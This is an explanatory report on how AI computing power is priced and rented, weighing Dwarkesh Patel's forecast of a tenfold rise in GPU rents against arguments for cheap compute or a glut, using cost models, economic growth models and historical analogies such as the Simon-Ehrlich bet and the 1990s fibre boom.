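# The price of AI computing power in a fast-growing AI economy, and who can still afford it

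## How AI computing power is bought, sold and priced

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The chips are used to train a model, by adjusting its internal numbers against large amounts of data, and then to run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. The processing capacity used for both is called compute. Most of what companies spend on AI chips goes to the American firm Nvidia, whose H100, released in 2022, and faster B200, released in 2024, have become the benchmarks for the price of compute. Belt and Thomas (2026), in *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, put the market at $360 billion in 2025 and expect it to reach roughly $2.3 trillion by 2030. It is much less clear how much compute a dollar will buy by then, which matters to everyone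 who has to rent these chips, from the largest AI companies to a university group studying whether their models are safe.

### Who sells and who rents

Nvidia sells its chips to companies that run data centres. Google and Amazon also design chips, mainly to use themselves and to rent out.

Cloud companies buy chips from chip makers and rent out time on them. Their cost of raising money varies, according to Patel and Nishball (2024) in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and a few Chinese firms) have large older businesses and borrow most cheaply. They also charge the most, since many corporate customers already keep their data with them. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda do little except rent out AI chips, and they pay more for their capital. A couple of dozen smaller neoclouds usually pay even more. Brokers and online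 marketplaces own no chips and take a cut for matching owners with renters. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientific research, puts the list price of an H100 at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and about $7 to $11 from hyperscalers.

The biggest renters are the AI companies that train the leading models. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone take about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. The smallest renters are start-ups, academics and independent researchers who may need one chip for a week. Some of them do not pay the market price. *AquiLLM* describes a system run on a single H100 through a grant-funded academic allocation, and SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* mentions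 a Chinese university that charges 1.2 yuan an hour for a smaller Nvidia card, compared with 1.92 on a commercial platform. Such subsidies protect researchers from market prices only until their allocation runs out.

### Spot and reserved rental

A renter can take a chip now at the spot price or sign a reserved contract for a fixed amount of capacity over months or years. Spot rental can be on-demand, where the customer keeps the chip until they choose to stop, or interruptible, which costs less because the provider may take the chip back. S&P Global Energy, which has begun to publish daily compute prices, assesses on-demand and interruptible prices separately.

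SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that on-demand providers post a fixed price and rarely change it, so changes in demand first affect how many chips sit idle. When no chips are idle, the posted price may stay the same for weeks even though nobody can rent at it.

Most spending on AI computing power goes through contracts. Smaller AI companies tend to sign for one to three years, while the leading ones sign for four or five and take clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of chips. The terms are private, and Belt and Thomas warn that list prices rarely match what large customers pay. They also report that customers commit to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. Reserving too much wastes money, but an AI company that reserves too little may be unable to train its next model. Cloud companies also benefit from signed contracts because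 they can borrow against them. Nebius raised about $775 million in July 2026, secured by its installed GPUs and its customers' contracted payments, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

Buyers who commit in advance usually get a discount. In October 2025, an H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $1.95 on a partly prepaid one-year contract, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The discount can disappear for the largest buyers, who need many chips in one place and strong security for their models. An essay on Dwarkesh Podcast cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, roughly twice the spot price.

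### Four prices that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether compute is getting cheaper are often talking about different prices.

**The price of a chip** is what a data-centre owner pays to buy one. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A chip also needs a server to run in, which adds considerably to the cost. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) cites a quotation of $600,000 for a complete system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per chip including its share of the rest of the system.

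**The price of a GPU-hour** is the rent for one chip for one hour. In August 2026 the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 cited prices from the data firm Silicon Data of nearly $3 for an H100 and $5.50 to $5.80 for a B200 (*算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*). Renters pay the same hourly rate however heavily they use the chip, and usage varies widely. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, 2025) tested eight language models on one machine with eight B200s and found that some workloads used a given part of the hardware, such as its memory connection, up to 45 times as heavily as others.

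**The price of a unit of calculation** accounts for the chip's speed. Epoch AI divides the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, so the same performance became about a third cheaper every year. Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the computing performance. Renters may not get the full benefit of these gains. The figures are based on purchase prices and the peak speed in each chip's specification, and they leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes of a similar series. Companies that rent out chips can also keep part of the improvement by charging more per hour.

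**The price of a token** is what the user of a finished model pays. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. AI companies quote prices per million tokens. A related measure is the price of reaching a fixed standard of quality. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year for models near the frontier.

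The price of a calculation or a token can fall while the price of a GPU-hour rises, because a chip's output per hour can grow faster than its rent. The cost of a calculation is the hourly rent divided by the number of calculations the chip does in an hour, and the computing cost of a token is the same rent divided by the number of tokens produced. In a hypothetical example, a chip that rents for $2 an hour and produces four million tokens in that time has a computing cost of 50 cents per million tokens. If the rent rises to $3 but better software and a more efficient model raise output to twelve million tokens an hour, the cost falls to 25 cents per million. The price charged to token buyers may then halve, even though the chip's rent has risen by 50%.

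Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, measured how batching tasks lets the same chip, at the same rent, produce more output. They had several open models solve 106 programming tasks, generating either one or eight candidate answers for each. Generating eight answers took more GPU time than generating one, but handing the tasks to the chip in batches rather than one at a time cut that extra time by 12% to 76%, depending on the model and the run.

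Their experiment also shows that the price per token is not enough to predict a customer's bill. At a fixed rate per token, one model's charge for a thousand requests rose from about $14 with one candidate answer to about $99 with eight, while the cost of running it only doubled, from about $19 to $37. Models that reason at length before answering also use more tokens, so an answer can become more expensive even if the price per token falls every year.

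### What a GPU-hour costs to provide

The rent on a chip has to cover the money tied up in it, its loss of value and the cost of keeping it running. Spread over the hours in which somebody rents it, that gives:

cost of a GPU-hour = (chip price × (cost of capital + yearly loss of value) + yearly running cost) ÷ hours rented per year

The cost of capital is the interest on borrowed money, or the return the owner's own money could have earned elsewhere. Running costs include electricity, cooling, space and repairs.

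Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run, loses 20% of its value a year, and is rented out for 7,008 hours a year, which is 80% of the time. If capital costs 10% a year, capital and lost value come to $9,000 a year. Adding running costs makes the total $12,000, or about $1.71 per rented hour. If the market price is $3 an hour, the remaining $1.29 is scarcity rent, the income above the full cost of providing the capacity. The owner earns it because there are too few chips to meet demand, and it adds up to about $9,000 a year on a $30,000 chip. In a competitive market, a return like that should attract new suppliers until the rent shrinks, provided they can get chips and electricity.

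Published estimates fall on both sides of $1.71 an hour. An older SemiAnalysis calculation puts the cost of an H100 at $1.525, even with the owner borrowing at 13%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gets only 78 cents, but it uses a cheaper card, leaves out the cost of capital and assumes that the card never stands idle. Feng and Stiller, who are more thorough, start from a $285,000 server with eight GPUs, add 18% for networking and storage, spread the sum over five years at 9.33% interest, and add hosting and operations. With the chips in use 70% of the time, they reach $2.40 an hour before electricity, which would cut the scarcity rent at a $3 market price to 60 cents or less. At 50% use, the cost rises to $3.40 and the owner loses money. Estimates of scarcity rent therefore depend heavily on the assumed idle time.

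The yearly loss of value is even harder to estimate. In the example above, an owner who expects the chip to become worthless in three years, losing a third of its price each year, needs to earn about $2.28 an hour. If the chip lasts six years, a common assumption in company accounts, the owner needs about $1.57. Nobody knows the true loss in advance, because an old chip's value depends on the rent it can still earn. Current rents suggest the longer life is more realistic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rental prices 9% to 143% above what a straight six-year decline would imply, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. Strong demand therefore raises the market price while lowering the owner's real cost, and a slump would do the reverse.

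The gain from scarcity can also be part of the chip's price. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin, whereas Google and Amazon get their own chips for closer to what they cost to make. A neocloud that pays Nvidia's price counts Nvidia's margin as part of its own cost. In SMM's quotations from China, one seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 machine when the highest monthly rent in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. A year at that rent would be 30% of the purchase price, which just covers the 10% and 20% in the illustration and leaves nothing for electricity, so the seller of the machine would have received the gain from scarcity. SMM cautions that this is a single quotation.

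When chips are plentiful, the price can sink well below full cost, because an owner who has already paid for a chip does better to rent it out at anything above its running costs than to leave it idle. In the illustration, those running costs are about 43 cents an hour. The investor David Cahn made this argument in 2024, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog. He said that GPU clouds have high fixed costs, low marginal costs and many new entrants, and that such businesses, like airlines, almost always compete their prices down to marginal cost. Forecasters therefore have room to disagree about the price of the same chip, anywhere from 43 cents to $3 an hour.

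### Recursive demand

Unlike demand for most goods, demand for compute might grow because compute has improved itself, through three loops that reinforce one another.

- **Earnings per chip.** A better model does more valuable work on the same hardware, so its owner can afford a higher rent. Dylan Patel, in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million.
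- **Reinvestment.** The AI company spends that revenue on more chips, trains a better model with them and earns more again. Patel describes the leading companies as putting their profit from inference straight into training.
- **AI as a researcher.** Once models can do AI research, they need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. If the research succeeds, the next models are better and the other two loops speed up.

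Each loop has a weakness. Rival models of similar quality would force token prices down, to the benefit of customers, who Patel thinks already keep most of the value. Revenue per chip can also stall when a company holds back its best model for safety reasons, which he thinks has begun to happen. The research loop has the least evidence behind it, since it depends on what AI researchers will be able to do in the next few years. Even if all three loops hold, they only imply that demand will grow, and the price depends on whether the supply of chips can keep up.

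The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2026 that the price of compute might rise tenfold as models become able to generate more revenue from each chip. The opposing forecast is that new supply and better efficiency will keep compute cheap, and that the industry may even overbuild. The investor David Sacks, quoted in Barchart's *David Sacks Says the Biggest Risk to the AI Buildout Isn’t Demand*, said the biggest risk was a glut of "dark GPUs", like the optical fibre that lay unused after the dotcom crash.

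## The case that computing power will become much dearer

Dwarkesh Patel wrote the essay behind the tenfold forecast in about two hours, as an experiment in quick blogging, and he warns at the start that he left important questions open. His first argument uses the accounts of the leading AI companies, whose revenue has grown faster than their compute, and it supports a price rise of about threefold in a year. The tenfold figure comes from his second argument, about what a chip would earn if it could do the work of a software engineer.

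### Revenue is growing faster than compute

In *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), his narrated version of the essay, Patel puts Anthropic's revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and expects $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026. If it grew tenfold again, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Patel sees no deep reason this has to happen, but he asks what else would have to be true if it did, since a leading company's compute only triples each year.

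An AI company's margin here is the share of its revenue left over after it has paid for the compute that serves its customers. That definition gives an identity:

revenue = inference share × compute × compute price ÷ (1 − margin)

The inference share is the fraction of the company's compute that serves customers, and the rest goes to training and research. If revenue grows tenfold while compute triples, the other terms must together account for a factor of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3.

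A higher inference share can supply little of this increase. Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI estimate that inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and he guesses that it now takes half or more. From half, the share could at most double, and only if OpenAI stopped training new models. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the share is nearer 40% and already falling, because the companies expect to gain more from research than from extra sales. If it fell from 50% to 40%, the price of compute and the margin would together have to supply a factor of 4.2.

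Dwarkesh Patel puts Anthropic's margin at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% on its Fable model in 2026. At 80%, a company charges $5 for every dollar it spends on compute. For a higher margin to supply the whole factor of 3.3, the company would have to charge about $16.70, a margin of 94%. Patel finds that hard to believe, because a company can only charge for the amount by which its model beats the next best one. If the margin and the inference share stayed where they are, the price of compute would have to rise by a factor of 3.3 in a year instead.

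A rise in margin from 40% to 80% triples revenue per dollar of compute, so it could account for most of the past year's gap with little change in the price of compute. As Patel argues, that gain would be hard to repeat, but his conclusion also depends on the growth rates he starts from. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, a margin of 88% would close the gap. In the interview, he also said that the leading companies' computing performance grows four to five times a year, because newer chips are faster. If performance grew 4.5 times while revenue grew tenfold, revenue per unit of performance would have to rise 2.2 times, which a margin of 91% would achieve.

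The price in the identity is also an average over old and new contracts. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from earlier in 2026, Dylan Patel says that OpenAI holds the vast majority of its compute on five-year deals. If a company's compute triples and the original third stays at its old price, new contracts must cost 4.5 times the old price to raise the average by a factor of 3.3. The price for a new customer could therefore rise by more than the average price in a large company's accounts.

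### What a chip could earn as an engineer

Dwarkesh Patel reckons that if a single H100 could run a model as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, based on current market rates for engineers. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, $250,000 is about $28.50 an hour. Patel calls this 15 times the spot price, which implies a spot price of $1.90. It is nine to ten times the price of nearly $3 that Silicon Data gave in August.

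The comparison only works while chips are scarce, because nobody would pay $28.50 if suppliers could provide unlimited chips for $2. Dylan Patel argued that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would fetch about $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027, because each generation does the same work for less. When buyers cannot get enough new chips, they bid for old ones based on what they can earn with them, which rises as AI improves. An H100 can produce more tokens with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, and customers value those tokens more. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost $1.40 to provide. Those contracts support the idea that earnings can set the price, though $2.40 is still far below $28.50.

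The comparison is conservative about working hours. A human engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so a model that kept up a human pace day and night would do the work of more than four people, and an hour of its chip would be worth $125. However, a chip used 70% of the time would earn only $175,000 a year at $28.50 an hour.

The assumption that one H100 can do the work of one engineer has much less support. In the earlier interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that an H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second, which is also one estimate for the human brain, but he called such numbers hand-wavy. He also said that the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the brain might have petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), gives a range of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second for the brain, or ten to a thousand H100s. If it takes ten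 chips to match an engineer, an hour on each is worth $2.85, roughly what it already costs.

The brain may be a poor guide to how much compute software needs, and the number of chips per engineer should fall as models become more efficient. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level of ability that required ten chips would require about one chip two years later.

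Even if $28.50 is the right value, the price could be lower. A customer who pays as much for an artificial engineer as for a human one saves nothing by switching, and the AI company wants its margin. If it kept 80% of the $28.50, it would have $5.70 left to pay for the chip, about twice the current rent. Competition could shrink that margin, but the money would then go to customers unless a shortage of chips let chip owners collect it. Patel says in the narrated version that he does not know whether the AI companies or their suppliers will get the surplus.

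### Ten million more engineers

The $250,000 is also a price set while engineers are scarce. Patel himself points out that if AI added ten million engineers, each might be worth less. He replies that this objection could be an example of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He says economists generally believe that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because it brings innovation and lets people specialise. If artificial engineers have the same effect, their work and the chips they run on will stay valuable. He concedes that the change may be too big and too fast for this pattern to hold.

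How far the wage falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers buy more engineering when its price drops by 1%. Suppose AI makes ten times as much engineering available. With an elasticity of one, employers spend the same total as before, and the wage falls to $25,000 a year. With an elasticity of two, it falls to about $79,000. The table combines these wages with the number of chips per engineer to give the value of an hour on an H100, before the AI company takes any margin.

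| H100s per engineer | Wage stays at $250,000 | Wage falls to $79,000 | Wage falls to $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.50 | $9.00 | $2.85 |
| 3 | $9.50 | $3.00 | $0.95 |
| 10 | $2.85 | $0.90 | $0.29 |

The price would rise tenfold only if both of Patel's assumptions are roughly right. If either overstates the chip's value by a factor of ten, an hour on the chip is worth no more than it costs today.

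Immigration is not much help in deciding which column to use. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, if current trends continue, OpenAI could go from the equivalent of 10 million AI workers this year to 100 million next year and a billion the year after. No country has absorbed skilled immigrants at that rate. New firms and specialities take years to develop, and wages could be low in the meantime. Patel assumed in the same conversation that a million new software engineers would lower the cost of hiring one. Immigrants also spend their pay, which creates work for other people, whereas an AI's earnings go to the companies that own the model and the chips.

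The history of automation gives Patel little support either. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, one speaker says that David Ricardo worried about machines replacing workers but missed that people would spend what they saved on cheaper automated goods on services, which created new jobs. The speaker does not predict that this will happen again, because people might spend their savings on more automated goods this time. But if it did, it would protect service workers' wages, and the work done by AI would become cheap.

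*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes a conflict between two well-supported principles. The first is that labour keeps its value as the population grows, because people find new things to do. The second is that growing demand for a product may raise its price at first but later lowers it, because manufacturers learn to make the product more cheaply. Economists call this an experience curve. An AI worker is both labour and a product that chip factories can make more of, so the first principle implies that its price will stay high and the second that it will fall. The outcome depends on how quickly the factories can expand compared with how quickly the economy finds uses for the extra workers.

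Patel acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have often been wrong. His example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who bet that a basket of commodities would become more expensive in the decade before 1990 and lost. Patel notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades, and argues that compute is harder to expand or replace than metals are. He expects compute to become cheap eventually, when robots can turn sand and copper into computers. His forecast covers the years before that, while compute only triples.

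### Wages and the price of compute in the long run

Restrepo's growth model also connects wages to the price of compute, but over a much longer period. It assumes that, for every type of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a unit of human work, and that the economy's stock of compute grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary. As compute accumulates, computers come to do every type of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them.

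If every type of work is a bottleneck, total output eventually becomes:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all human workers)

A is the extra output from one more unit of compute, which in a competitive market is also what a unit of compute earns. A worker earns A times the amount of compute needed to replace them, because hiring them saves the employer that much compute.

Patel starts from the wage and works out the rent on a chip, whereas in Restrepo's model the wage adjusts to the value of compute. If one H100 can replace one engineer, a rent of $28.50 an hour matches a salary of $250,000 a year, and a rent of $3 an hour matches a salary of about $26,000. The link between wages and compute is therefore no evidence that compute will become more expensive, because the wage could adjust while the rent stays the same.

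The real price of compute, meaning the amount of goods a unit of it can buy, settles at the constant A in the long run. Until then, it depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do the work and the economy only lacks chips, the price starts high and falls steadily as more chips arrive. If chips are plentiful but AI is not yet good enough, the price can jump when a breakthrough, such as an AI that suddenly matches human engineers, lets existing chips do more valuable work. Patel's price rise is possible in this model, but the price would tend to fall again as more chips became available.

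A version in which AI also does scientific research gives his forecast more support. Better technology raises the output of every chip, and Restrepo's equations imply that the real price of compute keeps rising too. Wages rise at the same rate, however, so compute becomes more expensive relative to goods but not relative to labour.

Restrepo does not explain where the compute comes from. In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) ask whether producing so much compute would be economically sustainable. They note that AI still costs far more than people for many tasks, and that companies may not build the extra chips until that changes. They add that materials such as rare earths could limit growth. The owners of those materials would then receive some of the income that goes to compute in Restrepo's model.

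*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) objects that AI may need far more compute for physical work than for office work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers often find mathematics easier than movement and perception, which are easy for people. Bara estimates that a robot handling objects needs 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second, compared with 10^11 to 10^13 for a language model doing a reasoning task. Bara also considers the possibility that no amount of compute will be enough for some physical jobs. If the economy cannot do without those jobs, workers would permanently keep a fixed share of income.

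He writes about wages, but his equations also apply to chips. When physical and mental work each receive half of all income and only people can do the physical half, output grows with the square root of compute. Each additional chip is then worth less than the one before, and ten times as much compute cuts the value of a chip by about two-thirds. Compute does not become more expensive either if AI can do physical work but needs a great deal of compute for it. As in the engineer example, the more chips it takes to replace a worker, the less each chip can earn by doing so.

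Bara's dates for these changes are unreliable. In his worked example, compute grows by 22% a year, and AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. He cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can perform 10^22 calculations per second, but then uses that number as their total for a year. With this error corrected, AI in his example would take over mental work immediately and physical work in about six years.

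### Why dearer compute might favour the best models

Dwarkesh Patel expects the companies with the best models to gain if compute becomes much more expensive in the next few years. He bases this on the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a better and a worse version of a product makes the better one relatively cheaper. In his example, a good apple costs $2 and a poor one $1, and a tariff then adds $1 to each. The good apple now costs one and a half times as much as the poor one instead of twice as much, so more people buy it.

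A rise in chip rents differs from a tariff because some models use more compute than others. In Dylan Patel's example, an H100 can produce either a million tokens an hour with Anthropic's Opus model or two million with the smaller Sonnet. If the rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the computing cost of a million tokens rises from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much to run as Sonnet, so there is no Alchian–Allen effect on computing costs alone.

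The essay's stronger argument is that a weaker model may use more compute to get the same result. Suppose the best model finishes a job in one chip-hour and its rival needs two. When a chip rents for $2 an hour, the best model saves $2. At $20 an hour it saves $20, and its owner can charge up to that much more than it spends on chips. The percentage margin is the same at both prices, because the job costs the rival $4 or $40 and the leader half that. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't support Patel's claim that the leader could charge much higher margins, although its profit on each chip-hour would be ten times as large.

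The extra profit gives the leader more to spend when it competes for chips, so Dwarkesh Patel concludes that a start-up without revenue will find it much harder to catch up. Dylan Patel adds that companies with long contracts would keep paying the old price while newcomers paid the new one. Dwarkesh Patel also expects less valuable uses of AI, such as making short videos, to disappear because nobody will pay enough for them. That is less certain, because if the compute needed for a fixed task keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as he estimates, a little over two years of progress would cancel a tenfold rise in rent.

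### How much the leading companies might pay

In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt, roughly two to four times today's price, to have 100 gigawatts of compute between them by the end of 2028. Reaching that goal, which he considers very aggressive, would take 70% to 80% of the new compute added that year. The two companies would have to outbid everyone else for it, and almost anyone can cover the present price of $10 million to $15 million by running an openly available model such as China's Kimi and selling the tokens.

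Dwarkesh Patel suggested a higher ceiling. If a gigawatt could support a million AI office workers, each worth $100,000 a year, it would bring in $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. This is seven to ten times the current cost of compute, but the AI company would not pass all of that revenue on to its suppliers. Dylan Patel thinks the leading companies could earn that much if safety concerns did not limit what they release, and he estimates that they could then pay $50 million per megawatt.

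Patel does not expect most buyers to face such prices soon. He predicts that most compute will still sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most cloud companies borrow against signed contracts, so they have to agree a price long before the chips are running. Meta and SpaceX can afford to build first and wait for a desperate buyer, and SpaceX has already obtained $25 million to $40 million per megawatt that way. Patel expects Nvidia and the makers of memory chips to respond by raising their own prices, which would give them part of the extra profit created by the shortage.

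## The case that computing power will stay cheap or fall into glut

People who expect cheap compute think high prices will lead sellers to make more AI chips and buyers to use fewer, but they disagree about how long the resulting low prices would last. Some expect a glut, in which prices crash for a year or two until demand catches up. Others expect compute to sell permanently for little more than it costs to provide. In a glut, it makes sense for renters to lock in the low price with a long contract, but they have no need to if compute stays cheap.

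### The wager on metal prices

The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich, which Dwarkesh Patel uses as an example of a failed scarcity forecast, is the best-known test of such forecasts. In 1980 Simon, an economist, challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men staked $200 on each. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon.

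All five metals became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the real fall in the basket's price at 36%. The cheque was for more than $360 (36% of $1,000) presumably because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, when about $1,600 bought what $1,000 had bought in 1980. Simon had predicted that people would respond to high prices by consuming less, searching for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, and that prices would end up lower than before the shortage.

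The decade also favoured Simon. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, but 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, a trade that pays off when an asset's price falls. Such a trade is more likely to succeed if the price starts unusually high, so a bet made during a shortage favours the optimist.

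The winner also depends on how one measures the price. HumanProgress divides it by hourly blue-collar pay, and Simon then wins 54.2% of the ten-year periods. Without the years when the United States was at war, he wins 69.9%. The original bet had a clause cancelling it if the country was at war on the final date, but applying that clause this broadly discards a third of the record.

The evidence favours Simon over more than a century. Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much as they did in 1900, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. Patel also expects compute to become cheap eventually, but his forecast is about the next few years. Metal prices have both risen and fallen over periods that short, so the long-run record hardly contradicts him.

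Patel thinks compute differs from metals because its supply responds less to price and it has fewer substitutes. He explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that AI computing capacity triples each year, but that a factor of 1.8 comes from taking over advanced chip-making capacity that used to serve other devices. He expects little of that capacity to be left to take over by the end of 2027, and without it growth would slow to about 1.7 times a year. His claim about substitutes is weaker, because better software lets fewer chips do the same work. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard shrinks by about two-thirds a year.

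### Investment that arrives late and all at once

Data centres and chip factories take years to plan and build, and a company that starts during a shortage cannot see how much capacity its rivals will add. Suppose customers want 50,000 more chips than exist, and ten cloud companies each order 10,000. Each order is reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 100,000 chips. Unless demand has grown by the time the chips arrive, the companies will have no customers for half of them at the old price.

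American telecoms companies overbuilt in this way when they laid optical fibre across the country in the late 1990s. The economist Hogendorn attributes the expansion to very fast growth in demand and exponential falls in the cost of sending data. Some companies badly overstated that growth. WorldCom was still claiming in 2000 that internet traffic doubled every three months, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher, estimated that it had roughly doubled each year since 1996. A company that believed WorldCom would have prepared for 256 times as much traffic after two years, when the true figure was about four times.

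Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use by mid-2001. That figure somewhat overstates the mistake, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and a company that has dug one may as well lay spare strands. Even so, investment fell sharply and billions of dollars appeared to have been wasted.

Bandwidth prices had shown little sign of the coming telecoms glut. Galbi (2000), then an economist at the American telecoms regulator, found in *Growth in the "New Economy"* that average bandwidth prices had fallen little in the second half of the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation, and that growth in bandwidth use had not sped up much. High GPU rents during a building boom are therefore weak evidence against a coming glut.

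Much of the surplus fibre from the 1990s telecom boom may never have been used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) says his impression is that companies left it dark because better fibre came on the market, and that some of them ran the new fibre through empty conduits from the boom. This is only an informed guess, and he was asking other engineers for solid data. If AI chips followed the same pattern, a long glut would leave many of them obsolete, but the buildings and power connections would still be useful for the next generation of chips.

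Memory chips have had shorter gluts. Micron, the largest American memory maker, reported revenue of $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year and $15.5 billion in 2023, after makers of phones and computers cut their orders and used up their stocks. It lost $5.8 billion that year and reduced its investment by more than 40%. Revenue recovered to $25.1 billion in 2024 and passed the old peak in 2025. The low prices hurt every producer and led them to cut back, which helped end the glut.

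David Sacks warned of "dark GPUs" on the All-In podcast in August 2026, a reference to the fibre boom. He was discussing Nvidia's plan for six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, which is a target because the agreements are preliminary. According to Barchart, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would guarantee up to about 25% of what a project's equipment is worth at the end of the deal. Such a guarantee makes lenders more willing to finance capacity that may turn out to be surplus. Sacks is optimistic about AI demand, but he worried that too many companies would rush to meet it.

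He then largely withdrew the warning, saying that local opposition makes data centres so hard to build that it will "almost guarantee" there is no oversupply. Such obstacles keep capacity scarce for now, but they also lengthen the delay between ordering and opening, and that delay leads companies to overbuild.

The technology analyst Evans gives a better reply in *Ways to think about token pricing*, which is that telecoms companies built fibre far ahead of demand, whereas AI companies are building far behind it. Evans adds that most of the cost of fibre was in the digging, while growing demand for AI requires more chips, so further growth would use up a surplus. If capacity exceeded demand by half and demand doubled every year, the surplus would last about seven months. If demand grew by only 20% a year, it would last more than two years. An overbuild is a good reason to expect a temporary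 glut, but not to expect compute to stay cheap afterwards.

### Chips that owners have already paid for

How far prices fall in a glut depends on how much an owner saves by switching a chip off. In the earlier example, running costs are about 43 cents per rented hour, and the owner also bears $9,000 a year in capital costs and lost value whether or not the chip is on. At $1 an hour, the owner takes in about $7,000 a year and loses $5,000 after all costs. The owner would lose $9,000 with the chip off, so it makes sense to keep renting it out. The lowest price an owner would accept may be below 43 cents, since some running costs, such as the building lease, continue even when the chip is off.

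Bankruptcies would not necessarily raise the price. Suppose a neocloud fails and its lender sells the chip for $5,000. At the same 10% cost of capital and 20% yearly loss of value, the new owner needs only 64 cents an hour to cover all costs, and can make money at prices that bankrupted the previous owner. Long contracts would not keep the spot price up either. A customer who has reserved too much capacity is better off subletting it cheaply than leaving it idle, if the contract allows it.

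But nobody would buy a new $30,000 chip to rent it out at 43 cents. Purchases would stop, and the surplus would shrink as demand grew and old chips wore out. Building would resume only when the expected price returned to the full cost of about $1.71. The running cost therefore limits how far the price can fall in a glut but has little effect on the long-run price.

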